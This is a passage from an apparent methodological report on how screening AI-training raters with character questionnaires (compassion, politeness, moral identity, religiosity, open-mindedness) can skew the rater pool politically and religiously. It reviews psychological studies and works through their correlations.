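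The regression coefficient does matter when a developer screens in two stages. If the developer selects for compassion and then adds a politeness test, it is choosing among people who vary less in compassion than applicants usually do. The politeness test will then move the pool further to the right than the simple correlation predicts, and may undo part of the leftward shift from selecting for compassion.

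### Are liberals more compassionate, or compassionate towards different people?

If liberals score higher on compassion, they may feel more concern for others overall, or their concern may go to the people the questionnaire happens to ask about. The psychologist Paul Bloom took the second view in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He accepted that empathy and liberal politics are somewhat associated, but thought the link was weaker than people believe. In his account, liberals tend to empathize with immigrants or minority victims of police violence, and conservatives with business owners, police officers or unborn children. On climate change, he saw more empathy in the conservative worry about workers who may lose their jobs than in the liberal concern for future populations.

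Morris (2020), in *Empathy and the Liberal-Conservative Political Divide in the U.S*, replied that all but one of the studies he discussed found more liberal views among people with higher general empathy. Most of these studies asked people to rate their own empathy, for example by saying whether they sometimes fail to feel sorry for others in trouble. One also tested how well people could read emotions from photographs of eyes, and a flattering self-image is less likely to explain scores on that test. Morris argues that empathy probably influences political attitudes and may have added to polarization.

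His tally supports a link, but counting the studies that agree doesn't show how strong the link is, and Bloom's claim was mainly about its strength. Morris also cites a Pew survey in which 86% of consistent liberals and 55% of consistent conservatives considered empathy most important to teach children. This shows how much people value empathy, which may differ from how much they feel. People who value it more may also be more willing to describe themselves as empathetic.

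*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence for Bloom's side. It reports seven studies of whom people care about. In one, 3,364 users of YourMorals.org rated their love for different groups. Conservatism correlated .065 with love of family, −.065 with love of friends and −.20 with love for all other people. The first two correlations are tiny, and the researchers urged caution about them. In a much larger sample, conservatism correlated .28 with identification with one's country and −.34 with identification with all humanity.

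Two further studies tested whether liberals give a larger share of their moral concern to nonhumans than conservatives do. The researchers asked participants to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 circles, running from immediate family through all people to animals, plants and everything in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (*r* = .32). With a fixed number of units, giving more to one group means giving less to another, so the researchers repeated the exercise with unlimited units. The correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to .14. The researchers could also now compare total concern, which had no significant correlation with political orientation (*r* = .04).

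This is the most direct evidence that the difference lies in the direction of concern rather than the amount, but it is not strong. With 263 people, the margin of error around .04 is about ±.12, so liberals could have slightly more total concern without the study detecting it. One person's hundred units also may not mean the same as another's. The evidence for a difference in direction is better, because that difference held in nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey, though results from Eastern Europe were more mixed.

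More recent American results look closer to Morris's view. *Trump supporters report higher levels of psychopathy, manipulativeness, callousness, and narcissism* (Dolan, 2025) describes two large surveys in which people with favourable views of Donald Trump reported less empathy and compassion. These are again self-reports, and attitudes to one politician are a poor stand-in for conservatism.

The two explanations have much the same immediate effect on a screen. Standard empathy items mostly ask about "other people" or "others", without saying who they are. If liberals feel more concern in general, they will score higher. If conservatives feel as much concern but reserve more of it for family and country, liberals will probably still score higher, because "others" suggests strangers. But asking about particular groups, including relatives and compatriots, should shrink the gap if Bloom is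 right and leave most of it if Morris is right.

A developer might reasonably want raters who care about strangers, since raters will never meet the users whose conversations they judge. It should then say so and measure concern for strangers, rather than claim to be selecting the people who care most.

### Decide which part the work needs

Politeness may do more than compassion to make a rater reliable. *Individual Differences in Good Manners Rather Than Compassion Predict Fair Allocations* reports four studies of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Across the studies, which had 798 participants in total, some playing for real money and some for imaginary sums, politeness predicted fair divisions and compassion did not. Compassion may still help raters notice that an answer would hurt someone, which the game doesn't test. But if the aim is to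 find people who follow rules and deal fairly when nobody can punish them, the results favour selecting for politeness, the part of agreeableness associated with right-leaning views.

Politeness also resembles Honesty-Humility, since people high in either are unaggressive and reluctant to exploit others. Politeness leans right and Honesty-Humility leans left, but most of the left-wing link in Honesty-Humility comes from its humility half. Polite people may be just as unwilling to cheat without objecting to luxury. A developer that wants only the traits the two share could compare the politeness scale with the honesty half of Honesty-Humility among its own applicants, and use whichever has the smaller political skew.

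Screening on total agreeableness can change the rater pool even if the score has no left-right skew. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* reports results from a 44-item Big Five test taken by 29,043 people, including 2,615 libertarians. Libertarians scored below both liberals and conservatives on agreeableness. Other research finds that they are low in general empathy and give little weight to loyalty, authority and purity. A screen for both compassion and politeness would therefore tend to remove people who are sceptical of both redistribution and traditional authority. A single left-right question might not reveal their absence, since libertarians side with the right on some issues and the left on others.

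The developer should therefore score compassion and politeness separately, even if it plans to use only the total. It can then compare each score, and the total, with the measures of outlook it uses for Honesty-Humility. If compassion goes with lower SDO and politeness with higher RWA, selecting on the total may produce a pool that is both more egalitarian and more traditional than the applicants, and the two shifts could again cancel out on the left-right scale.

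## Check which virtues a moral identity scale lists

The standard moral identity scale describes a moral person using nine traits, which do not include loyalty, respect for authority, piety or courage. A character screen based on it can therefore favor one moral outlook, even though a socialist and a traditionalist can both care deeply about being good. The scale's two halves also lean in opposite political directions, so the direction of the skew depends on which half the developer uses.

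### How the scale works

Aquino and Reed published the scale in 2002 in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*. Respondents read nine words: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. They picture a person with these traits, either themselves or someone else, and imagine how that person would think, feel and act. Then they rate how much they agree with each of ten statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

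Five of the statements measure internalization. People rate, for example, whether having the traits is an important part of who they are, and whether they would be ashamed to have them. The other five measure symbolization, or whether people's clothes, hobbies, reading, memberships and activities show others that they have the traits. None of the internalization statements requires people to claim that they are kind or honest, so a rude person who sincerely wants to be kind can score high on them.

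The nine traits came from 228 business students at the University of Delaware, who were nearly 90% white and had an average age of 20. Aquino and Reed asked them to list the qualities of a moral person, collected 376 different answers, and merged synonyms until 19 traits remained. They kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had mentioned and dropped the other ten, including "loyal" and "religious".

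In a second check, 137 people rated how necessary each of the nine traits is for being a moral person. Honesty averaged 4.8 out of 5 and fairness 4.5, while friendliness, generosity and hard work averaged about 3.5. The only other traits these people rated were "selfish", "ruthless" and "distant". The check therefore shows that "friendly" describes a moral person better than "ruthless" does, but it did not compare "friendly" with "loyal". Aquino and Reed accepted that another sample might have produced a slightly different list. Students at a religious college or a military academy might well have named faith or loyalty often enough to pass the 30% cutoff.

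### What the list leaves out

The table sorts the 19 traits by moral foundation and adds some virtues missing from all of them. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and honesty in particular could go in more than one row.

| Foundation | On the scale | Among the 19, but dropped | Not among the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring, compassionate, friendly, generous, helpful, kind | Considerate, forgiving, giving, understanding | |
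| Fairness | Fair, honest | Trustworthy | |
| Loyalty | | Loyal | Patriotic, self-sacrificing |
| Authority | | | Respectful, obedient |
| Purity | | Religious | Chaste, self-controlled |
| No clear foundation | Hardworking | Conscientious, dependable, ethical | Courageous |

Six of the nine traits are forms of care, and none belongs to a binding foundation. "Hardworking" is the only trait that may appeal more to the right, because it fits the idea that people should get what they have earned. Someone who thinks being good mainly means being loyal to family, country or God will find little of that on the list, but may value kindness and honesty as much as anyone else.

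Aquino and Reed replied to this kind of objection by proposing that moral traits form a network in memory, so the words "kind" and "honest" also bring to mind whatever else a person associates with being good. A devout reader would think of piety without seeing the word. The list would then need to include only some of the traits each person considers moral.

They tested this indirectly with an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with themselves. A month after completing the scale, 124 students took the test with all 19 traits and their opposites. Internalization correlated .33 with how readily they paired the moral traits with "me". Symbolization correlated .11, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Aquino and Reed called the result preliminary, and it does little to support their reply. Nine of the 19 traits were already on the scale, and only two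 of the other ten, "loyal" and "religious", belong to a binding foundation. The correlation with internalization could have been much the same if those two had contributed nothing.

### Each subscale goes with different moral foundations

The online survey by Dawson and colleagues suggests that people who care strongly about purity or authority are less likely to score high on internalization than people who care strongly about harm. If the list simply called up each person's own morality, both groups should be equally likely to score high. The researchers recruited 401 workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Anthropic found raters in 2022. They removed suspected bots and careless respondents and analysed the remaining 329, most of whom were white.

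Dawson and colleagues reported the evidence for each link as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a link with how well they fit no link. With 329 people, their Bayes factors correspond to roughly these correlations:

| Foundation | Internalization | Symbolization |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .4 | No clear link |
| Fairness | .3 | No clear link |
| Loyalty | No clear link | .4 |
| Authority | No clear link | .3 |
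| Purity | No clear link | .3 |

People who scored high on internalization did not care less about loyalty or authority than other people did, although the two columns look like opposites. A negative link with loyalty appeared only when the researchers analysed the foundations together and adjusted for politics and demographics. In the same analysis, care was positively linked to both subscales. Since a screen uses unadjusted scores, selecting on internalization should raise the pool's concern about harm and fairness and leave its respect for authority roughly unchanged. Selecting on symbolization should raise the weight the pool gives to all three binding foundations.

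Both subscales use the same nine traits, so the trait list can't be the whole explanation. The statements matter too. People who belong to a congregation or a veterans' association can easily agree that their memberships show others what they value, but someone who is kind mostly in private has less reason to agree.

### Links with politics and religion

The most useful data on politics come from McHugh, Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Identity Predicts Adherence to COVID‐19 Mitigation Procedures Depending on Political Ideology*. In April 2020 they surveyed 1,471 people in the United States and 509 in New Zealand, who rated their own politics from 0 (extremely liberal or left) to 10 (extremely conservative or right). The last row of the table is a calculation from their figures for a screen that adds up all ten answers.

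| Score used | *r* with right-wing orientation, USA | *r*, New Zealand | Of 100 higher scorers, number right of the midpoint (USA / New Zealand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | −.14 | −.22 | 46 / 43 |
| Symbolization | .33 | .14 | 61 / 54 |
| All ten answers | .15 | −.04 | 55 / 49 |

Selecting for Symbolization shifts an American rater pool to the right more than selecting for Honesty-Humility shifts the average country's pool to the left. As with agreeableness, the total score hides two opposite tendencies. It appears politically neutral in New Zealand but leans right in the United States.

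Part of the symbolization figure may come from how people use rating scales. Agreeing with any of the five symbolization statements raises the score, and high numbers on the political question meant "conservative". People who tend to choose high numbers on any question would therefore look both more right-wing and keener to display their morality. Two of the five internalization statements are reversed, which limits this effect on that subscale. The correlation between the two subscales gives this explanation some support, since it was about .4 in Aquino and Reed's samples but −.02 in this survey.

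The evidence on religion is more limited. Aquino and Reed gave 148 students a five-item measure of orthodox Christian beliefs, which correlated .27 with symbolization and .13 with internalization. With that sample size, the margin of error around .13 is about ±.16, so internalization may be unrelated to religious belief or as strongly related to it as symbolization is. The measure also covers only one religion.

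The evidence on politics is limited to two wealthy English-speaking countries. But McHugh and colleagues drew their data from a project that surveyed 46,450 people in 67 countries, so researchers could probably calculate the same correlations for many more countries.

### Sex, age and country

*Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?*, published in July 2026, compared scores on the internalization and symbolization subscales across 67 countries. Women scored higher than men on both, and older people scored slightly higher than younger people in the same country. Like a screen on Honesty-Humility, a moral identity screen would probably admit more women.

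The subscales again differed in how they related to hierarchy. Internalization was higher in collectivist countries and in countries with low "power distance", where people are less willing to accept an unequal distribution of power. Symbolization was higher in collectivist countries and in countries with high power distance, but only among younger participants. A single cut-off for all countries is therefore as risky here as with Honesty-Humility, and switching subscales could change which countries' applicants it favours.

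The scale also may not measure the same thing in all these places. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* notes that some researchers doubt whether moral identity motivates moral action outside Western cultures. If it doesn't, a screen could change the make-up of a rater pool in Manila without selecting people who behave any better.

### Who remains among people with the same views

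A screen can also change which conservatives or traditionalists pass, even if the same number do. In *The Moral Ties That Bind . . . Even to Out-Groups*, Smith, Aquino and colleagues (2014) studied whether people who strongly endorse the binding foundations are always more willing to harm outsiders. They randomly split 687 visitors to YourMorals.org into two samples and asked how often torture is justified in interrogating suspected terrorists, from 1 (often) to 4 (never). They measured moral identity using only the internalization subscale.

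People who put more weight on the binding foundations condemned torture less, but the link was weaker among those with a strong moral identity. It almost vanished in the first sample and shrank by about a third in the second, which used the standard Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The published coefficients give a rough estimate of what a screen would do. Among people well above average on the binding foundations, those who scored one standard deviation higher on moral identity condemned torture about 0.1 points more in the first sample and 0.2 points more in the second.

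These effects are small, and conservatives made up only 14% of the first sample and 11% of the second. A third study had just 53 students, who imagined that an avalanche had stranded them with a child and too little water, near a group of foreigners who also had a child. Some students had first written a story about themselves using words such as "fair" and "honest". In that group, stronger binding foundations went with less willingness to share the water among students with a weak moral identity, but the researchers found no such link among those with a strong one. Among the other students, moral identity made no clear difference.

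Smith and colleagues suggest that a strong moral identity leads people to care about the welfare of a wider range of others. If so, screening raters for internalization would tend to keep the traditionalists who care about outsiders. A developer may want that, but the traditionalists in its pool would be less typical of traditionalists in general.

The COVID-19 survey shows that a strong moral identity can also widen the divide between liberals and conservatives. In the United States, liberals and moderates who scored higher on internalization gave more support to restrictions such as closing bars. Among conservatives, the link was weaker or reversed. McHugh and colleagues argue that in a polarised country, people who care more about morality act more firmly on their own side's idea of what is right. New Zealand, which is less polarised, showed no such division over restrictions.

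To find these effects, the developer has to ask applicants about the subjects the raters will judge, then compare the answers of the conservatives who pass with those of all the conservatives who applied, and do the same for liberals. Matching the numbers of conservative and liberal raters would not reveal either effect.

### Does the scale predict good behaviour?

A modest skew may be worth accepting if the screen selects people who behave better. Aquino and Reed's strongest evidence on this comes from a school food drive. Three months after 145 Florida students completed the scale, their teacher invited them to bring in food for the needy and secretly noted who did. Internalization correlated .25 with donating anything and .28 with the number of cans. The correlations for symbolization were .14 and .06, neither distinguishable from zero. Symbolization did predict volunteering in a survey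 of 330 alumni, but the volunteering was self-reported.

Hertz and Krettenauer pooled 111 studies in 2016 and found that moral identity correlated .22 on average with moral behaviour. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports. With a correlation of .22, about 57 of the 100 higher scorers would be in the better-behaved half of the applicants. In New Zealand, if the developer used internalization, about 57 of the same 100 would be left of the political midpoint, so the political skew would be about as large as the gain in conduct.

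Care dominates the list of virtues, and much of the behaviour in Aquino and Reed's studies, such as donating food or visiting nursing homes, is also a form of care. These results do not show whether high scorers would still rate carefully hundreds of answers into the day.

Asking people who know an applicant may work better. *What is the moral person like?* (Pringle, Sun and Carlson, 2024) compared 458 people's accounts of their own morality with accounts by others. People whom both sides rated as moral tended to be higher in Honesty-Humility, and they gave away more in a laboratory game. People who rated themselves more highly than others rated them were more inclined to endorse various moral foundations. References could therefore select for conduct with less effect on outlook. However, people whose reputation was better than their self-image put less weight on loyalty, so references may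 skew the selection too.

### Choose a subscale and try a wider list

A developer that uses the scale should normally use internalization alone, because it predicted what students did when they did not know anyone was recording it. Symbolization gives higher scores to people who display their morality, has the larger political skew in the United States, and is somewhat more open to flattering self-descriptions.

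Even internalization scores are too imprecise to rank applicants well. Among 347 alumni, the average was 4.6 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a perfect score was only one standard deviation above average. When 148 students retook the scale after four to six weeks, their two internalization scores correlated only .49. With that correlation, about a third of the people in the top half on one occasion would be in the bottom half on the other. A low cut-off that rejects the few applicants who don't care about being honest or fair is easier to defend than a high one meant to find the most moral.

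Switching to another questionnaire won't necessarily change the list of virtues. *The Moral Self-Image Scale*, for example, reuses the same nine traits. *Exploring the association between character strengths and moral functioning*, by Han, Dawson and colleagues, compares moral identity with 24 character strengths, including bravery and spirituality. A developer who wants a wider choice could draw on those, or write a list suited to the rater's job, with traits such as "careful" and "impartial". *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure* already presents a moral identity scale for engineers.

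A developer can easily test the effect of a new list by giving a random half of its applicants the standard nine traits and the other half a list that also includes words such as "loyal", "respectful", "self-controlled" and "courageous", with the same statements for both. The developer then compares how strongly each half's scores correlate with political orientation, SDO, RWA and religiosity. With 1,000 applicants in each half, the margin of error on the difference between two correlations is about ±.09, so the test could detect a change from −.20 to −.05 but probably not one from −.20 to −.15.

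If the correlations barely change, Aquino and Reed's reply holds well enough for that pool and the developer can keep the standard list. If they move towards zero, the choice of words caused part of the skew. The wider list could instead favour the right, since "loyal" and "respectful" are no more neutral than "caring" and "kind".

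## Check for religious skew separately from political skew

A pool of raters can match the applicants politically and still contain a larger or smaller share of religious people than the applicant pool. People who describe themselves as kind and fair tend to be slightly more religious than average. Some of these virtues are also more common on the left, yet religious people lean right in many countries. A question about politics can't fully reveal a religious skew, so a developer needs to ask about religion separately.

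### Altruism goes with religion and with the left

The clearest example is the altruism scale in the 33-country study, whose respondents also rated how religious they were from 1 to 7. These are the average correlations across countries:

- altruism and religiosity: .20
- altruism and right-wing orientation: −.20
- religiosity and right-wing orientation: .17

Altruistic people are more religious than average, and religious people are further right than average, but altruistic people are further left. Statisticians call this pattern *suppression*, because religiosity hides part of the link between altruism and the left. A regression shows how much, by comparing people who are equally religious:

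(−.20 − (.20 × .17)) / (1 − .20²) = −.234 / .96 = −.24

Among equally altruistic people, the same calculation gives .22 for religiosity. The plain correlation of −.20 is the sum of a leftward association of −.24 from altruism itself and a small rightward association of .04 (.20 × .22) from the religiosity that tends to come with it.

The suppression is stronger in the United States, where religiosity correlated .36 with right-wing orientation. Altruism correlated −.14 with right-wing orientation there, and −.24 once the researchers controlled for religiosity.

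Both plain correlations affect a screened pool at once. The table divides people at the midpoints of religiosity and political orientation. Its figures are based on the average correlations and assume bell curves. "Secular" means only less religious than the midpoint. The figures are rounded, so they may not add up exactly.

| Group | Per 100 applicants | Per 100 higher scorers on altruism |
|---|---|---|
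| Religious and left | 22 | 29 |
| Religious and right | 28 | 28 |
| Secular and left | 28 | 28 |
| Secular and right | 22 | 16 |

The religious right and the secular left, the two groups that most accounts of this divide focus on, keep their shares. The religious left gains, and the secular right loses more than a quarter of its members. If the developer asked only about politics, it would find that about 56% of the pool is on the left. If it admitted equal numbers of high scorers from the left and right, the religious share would rise from 56% to 57%, because high scorers on the right are more religious than those on the left.

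Individual countries differ from these averages. In a 2009 Gallup poll, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives ranged from 17% in Sweden to 99% in Indonesia. Across the 33 countries, this share correlated .72 with the altruism-politics correlation. The sign is positive because the altruism-politics correlation is usually negative and tends to be closer to zero in more religious countries. An altruism screen would therefore tend to shift the political makeup of a rater pool more in a secular country than in a religious one.

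Politics is also a poor guide to religion in many places. In Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, religiosity had almost no correlation with right-wing orientation, so a developer who balanced a Danish pool between left and right would still know almost nothing about its religious make-up. Even at the American correlation of .36, about 38 of the 100 more religious applicants would be left of the political midpoint.

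### Which virtue scales favour believers

Saroglou's 2010 meta-analysis found weak positive links between religiosity and two of the Big Five traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Ashton and Lee (2021), in *A review of personality/religiousness associations*, add Honesty-Humility. They describe all three links as small, but say religiosity is somewhat more strongly linked to narrower traits such as altruism, fairness and forgivingness.

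*Religiousness and the HEXACO personality factors and facets* (Ashton and Lee, 2019) surveyed nearly 200,000 people online. Religiousness correlated below .15 with several broad factors but above .20 with altruism and the fairness facet of Honesty-Humility. People who gave their own religiousness the highest rating scored about one standard deviation higher on those two scales than people who gave it the lowest.

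Fairness had the weakest political link of the four facets, so a developer looking only at politics might keep the fairness items and drop those on money and status. The pool would then lean less to the left, but the screen would depend more on fairness, the facet that stands out for its link with religion.

A small study shows how a screen could pass a political check and fail a religious one. In *Blessed are the meek* (2014), Silvia and colleagues surveyed 137 undergraduates. Honesty-Humility predicted nearly all their measures of religion but had no significant relation to measures of broader ideology, including liberalism-conservatism and right-wing authoritarianism. With so few students, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±.17, so the study could have missed a modest political link.

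The evidence on HEXACO agreeableness is mixed. *Blessed are the meek* reports that it has essentially no effect on religion, whereas *Religious, honest and humble* ranks it second to Honesty-Humility among the HEXACO factors linked to religiosity. Its facets may relate to religiosity in opposite directions. Forgivingness goes with higher religiosity in Ashton and Lee's review, but patience tended to predict lower religiosity among the 137 undergraduates.

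The links between religion and virtue extend beyond Christians. Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed more than 15,000 people from college communities in 61 countries for *Personality and conceptions of religiosity across the world’s religions* (2024). Religiosity was correlated with agreeableness, conscientiousness and fairness, and the links were stronger in less developed, more collectivist and more conflict-ridden countries. Ashton and Lee likewise find that the links are weak in relatively non-religious countries and moderately strong in highly religious ones.

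For Honesty-Humility, this is roughly the reverse of the political pattern. Its link with left-wing views was strong in Denmark and close to zero in the Philippines, so the same questionnaire may select for left-wing views in Denmark and for religiosity in the Philippines.

### How believers' moral concerns differ

The religious make-up of a pool matters because believers and non-believers differ more in moral outlook than in how virtuous they say they are. *Religious moral righteousness over care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2021) pooled 45 studies that measured religion and the five moral foundations. The table gives the average correlations.

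| Foundation | Religiosity, all studies | Religiosity, USA | Religiosity, other Western countries | Fundamentalism | Spirituality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .09 | .08 | .13 | .00 | .30 |
| Fairness | −.02 | −.03 | .03 | −.13 | .19 |
| Loyalty | .26 | .28 | .19 | .29 | .18 |
| Authority | .31 | .35 | .16 | .38 | .13 |
| Purity | .51 | .55 | .37 | .62 | .37 |

Purity is linked more strongly to religiosity than to conservatism, which correlated .36 with purity in Castilla-Estévez's meta-analysis. Of the 100 people who care most about purity, about 67 would be more religious than the midpoint. The link between religiosity and fairness again depends on how fairness is defined. Believers score higher on the personality facet, which is about not cheating, but no higher on the moral foundation, which is partly about equality.

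Saroglou and Craninx's correlations support the claim that believers differ from non-believers much more on the binding foundations than on care. They don't establish the broader conclusion Saroglou and Craninx draw, that religious morality puts righteousness above care. Religiosity correlates .09 with care and .51 with purity, but most believers could still rank care first, since nearly everyone scores high on care, which leaves less room for differences.

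One question in the standard purity scale mentions God, which inflates the scale's correlation with religiosity. In the researchers' own Belgian studies, the correlation was .45 with that question and .32 without it. The results also varied a good deal between studies. The researchers expect a new study to find a correlation between −.08 and .26 for care and between .25 and .70 for purity, so only the purity range is entirely above zero.

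Politics accounts for some, but not most, of the difference between believers and non-believers in support for the binding foundations. In *The amoral atheist?*, Ståhl (2021) surveyed 2,131 people in the United States and Sweden. Belief in God accounted for 12.5% of the variance in that support, and 9.7% after he controlled for political orientation. It accounted for less than 1% of the variance in support for care and fairness combined.

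Believers also reason differently about some dilemmas. Saroglou and Craninx reviewed 27 studies in which religious people tended to judge by rules and non-religious people by outcomes. One such dilemma is whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a dying acquaintance from harm. In a Belgian study, religious people were more likely to keep to the rule when breaking it would prevent only minor harm, but not when the harm was severe. A rater comparing two answers to such a question may also have to choose between following the rule and preventing the harm, and the rater's position on a left-right scale does little to predict that choice.

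### Fundamentalist and spiritual believers

The kind of religion also matters, so a count of believers isn't enough. In these studies, *fundamentalism* means strict orthodoxy and a literal reading of scripture, while *spirituality* means a looser sense of the sacred. Ashton and Lee report that fundamentalists tend to score lower on Openness and spiritual people higher. Earlier research found that traditional religiosity was strongly tied to RWA but not to SDO, while spirituality was roughly unrelated to RWA and associated with slightly lower SDO.

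In Saroglou and Craninx's figures, spiritual people cared more about all five foundations, while fundamentalists cared more only about the three binding ones. If a compassion screen replaced fundamentalists with spiritual believers, the number of religious raters could stay the same while the pool's views on equality and authority changed. Saroglou and Craninx call the spirituality results preliminary because they come from just three studies.

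A New Zealand survey of 1,512 religious people supports the distinction. *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* (Bulbulia, Osborne and Sibley, 2013) found that people who treat faith as an open-ended search put more weight on fairness and less on authority. People who value religion as good in itself also put less weight on authority, but much more on purity. The authority questions don't mention religious authority, and a devout person may be wary of secular authority.

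### Do religious people describe themselves too favourably?

If believers exaggerate their virtues, a character screen will admit too many of them for the wrong reason.

The best evidence that self-reports favour religious people comes from comparing those reports with measured behaviour. Kelly, Kramer and Shariff's 2024 paper, *Religiosity Predicts Prosociality, Especially When Measured by Self-Report*, pooled 237 samples with 811,663 people. Religiosity correlated .15 with self-reported helpful behaviour, but only .06 with helpful behaviour that researchers measured directly. At those values, about 55 of every 100 people in the more religious half would rank in the more helpful half by their own reports, and about 52 would by the researchers' measures.

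Kelly and colleagues offer three explanations. Laboratory tasks may miss much of the good that religious people do. Believers may overstate how much they help. Or people who like to think well of themselves may be more likely to call themselves both religious and kind. The third explanation would also help explain why the links are stronger in religious countries, where being religious is something to be proud of. But the same pattern would appear if religion influences conduct more where more people practise it.

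To test whether people use religion to feel good about themselves, *Religiosity as self-enhancement* (2010) examined how religiosity relates to giving flattering answers about oneself. Psychologists measure this habit with questions whose ideal answer is too good to be true of most people. Ståhl gave 250 American workers on Mechanical Turk such a questionnaire, which covered both deliberate image management and an honestly inflated view of oneself. With both controlled for, religiosity accounted for 22% of the variance in binding foundations, down from 26%, so flattering answers explain little of that link.

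This test has two limits. It concerned moral views rather than virtues, and people have less reason to exaggerate respect for authority than to exaggerate kindness. Also, one item is about whether people avoid listening to private conversations. Someone who truthfully claims to avoid it gets the same mark as someone who lies, so controlling for the score may remove real scruples along with false ones.

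In the same survey and an earlier one of 179 workers, religiosity was unrelated to how willing respondents said they were to act unethically for personal success. That attitude is close to what Honesty-Humility measures.

The result may also depend on how researchers measure religion. In *Why Do You Believe in God?*, Talmont-Kaminski and Wojcik (2017) reanalysed data on religion and empathy. People's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves helped explain why frequent worshippers reported more empathy, but it did not explain the link between empathy and belief.

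Studies of behaviour give mixed results on whether religious people are more generous. In *Religious Pro-Sociality?* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman, 2014), 766 adults in Granada played games about dividing money, and those without a religion came closer to purely selfish play. But a review that Ståhl cites found that religious people generally gave no more than others in experiments where donations were private and went to secular causes.

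The dispute is partly about who benefits. *Helping Across Boundaries* describes a moderate tendency among religious people to help members of their own group more, and *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality* (2012) asks why such help shouldn't count as prosocial. In Ashton and Lee's survey, religious people scored higher on altruism but were no more favourable to foreign aid or multicultural immigration. A rater's work affects strangers, so a developer has the same reason to ask directly about concern for strangers as about compassion.

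Ashton and Lee conclude that the link between religiousness and prosocial traits is not just a product of self-report. Believers probably behave slightly more prosocially than non-believers, with a somewhat larger difference in how the two groups describe themselves. Because a screen relies on self-descriptions, it will favour believers by the larger amount.

### Measure religion in each applicant pool

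At a minimum, the developer should ask applicants how religious they are, how often they worship, and whether they read scripture literally or think of themselves as spiritual. These questions should come after the character test, with the same promise as for the political questions. The developer can then correlate each answer with the character score, country by country, and compare the four groups in the altruism table before and after the screen.

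The direction of the skew will depend on the scale. Screening on the fairness facet would barely move the political average of a typical pool, but at a correlation of .20 with religiosity, about 56 of the 100 higher scorers would be more religious than the midpoint. Screening on symbolization would probably favour believers too, because it is linked with orthodox Christian beliefs. A test weighted towards patience, or some scales of open-mindedness, could instead admit slightly fewer believers.

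## Find out whether the trait differs or the question is biased

When people on the left and right score differently on a virtue, the gap may be real, or the questionnaire may have produced part of it. In the best-documented case, a small change to the wording of a scale of open-minded thinking cut its correlation with religious belief by about half. A developer should therefore test a scale before deciding whether a skew reflects a real difference between people or a flaw in the questions.

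Four explanations are possible, and several can apply to the same scale.

| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The groups really differ | People on one side cheat less | Compare scores with observed behaviour and with reports from people who know the applicants |
| An item states a political attitude | A "kindness" item is about welfare spending | Ask people from both sides to flag such items, then recalculate the correlation without them |
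| Groups read an item differently | Believers take "beliefs" to mean their faith | Give two wordings to random halves of the pool, and compare people with equal scores on the other items |
| People disagree about what the virtue is | Some see a love of luxury as a vice, others as a harmless taste | Ask people from both sides whether the item describes a good person |

### Items that state a political attitude

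This fault is the easiest to find, because reading the items is often enough. The 33-country study points to two NEO facets whose items include political attitudes, tender-mindedness (the sympathy facet of agreeableness) and openness to values (a facet of openness). In 2006, Akrami and Ekehammar compared each facet with the rest of its trait.

| Facet | Compared with | *r* for this facet | Average *r* for the trait's other facets |
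|---|---|---|---|
| Tender-mindedness | SDO | −.60 | −.28 |
| Openness to values | RWA | −.65 | −.27 |

A high correlation doesn't prove that a facet has political content, since sympathy might be the part of agreeableness most closely related to views on equality. But tender-mindedness stands out enough that its items should be read carefully. Its effect on the total score's correlation with SDO is smaller than the table suggests. If the six facets of NEO agreeableness correlate .35 with each other (an assumed figure), the total would correlate about −.49 with SDO, and about −.40 without tender-mindedness. The political items would then strengthen the link but not be its main source.

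*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) gives examples from items that measure openness to values. On one item, people lose points if they think society should look to religious authorities on moral questions. No matching item covers secular authorities, and Stanovich and Toplak ask whether relying on a theologian is more closed-minded than relying on a university bioethicist. On another item, people gain points for agreeing that other societies' ideas of right and wrong may be right for them. Stanovich and Toplak think only the multicultural left holds that view strongly. They may be overstating this, since a conservative who wants every nation to keep its own traditions could also agree.

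Integrity tests may have the opposite fault. Some employers use "overt" integrity tests, in which applicants answer direct questions about theft, including how severely a company should punish it. Support for punishing people who break norms is part of the definition of RWA. Imagine two equally honest cashiers. One would fire a colleague for taking a box of pens, while the other would give a warning. The stricter cashier gets the higher integrity score.

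A test with many items on punishment should favor applicants on the political right. This is a prediction from the items' wording, not a measured result. A developer can check it by scoring those items separately from the ones on the applicant's own conduct. The punishment items may still be worth keeping if people who excuse theft steal more.

### How one word made believers look closed-minded

*Actively open-minded thinking* is people's willingness to consider other opinions, weigh evidence that contradicts their own view and put off a conclusion. A developer might well want this in raters, who often have to judge answers they disagree with. Stanovich and West published the first widely used scale for it in 1997. Stanovich and Toplak later found that part of the scale was unfair to religious people.

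The trouble began in 1999, when Stanovich and two colleagues added nine items about changing one's beliefs. In one of them, people lose points for agreeing that "one should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs". These items made up a quarter to a third of the group's own long questionnaires. Other researchers wanted something quicker, and these items made up a much larger share of their short versions. Piazza and Landy (2013) used a seven-item version, and Baron and colleagues (2015) and Bronstein and colleagues (2019) each used eight items.

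| Scale | Items about revising beliefs | *r* with religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Piazza and Landy | 5 of 7 (71%) | −.58 to −.70 |
| Bronstein and colleagues | 5 of 8 (63%) | −.67 (fundamentalism) |
| Baron and colleagues | 4 of 8 (50%) | −.61 |
| Stanovich's group, long versions | 24% to 30% | −.25 to −.40 |

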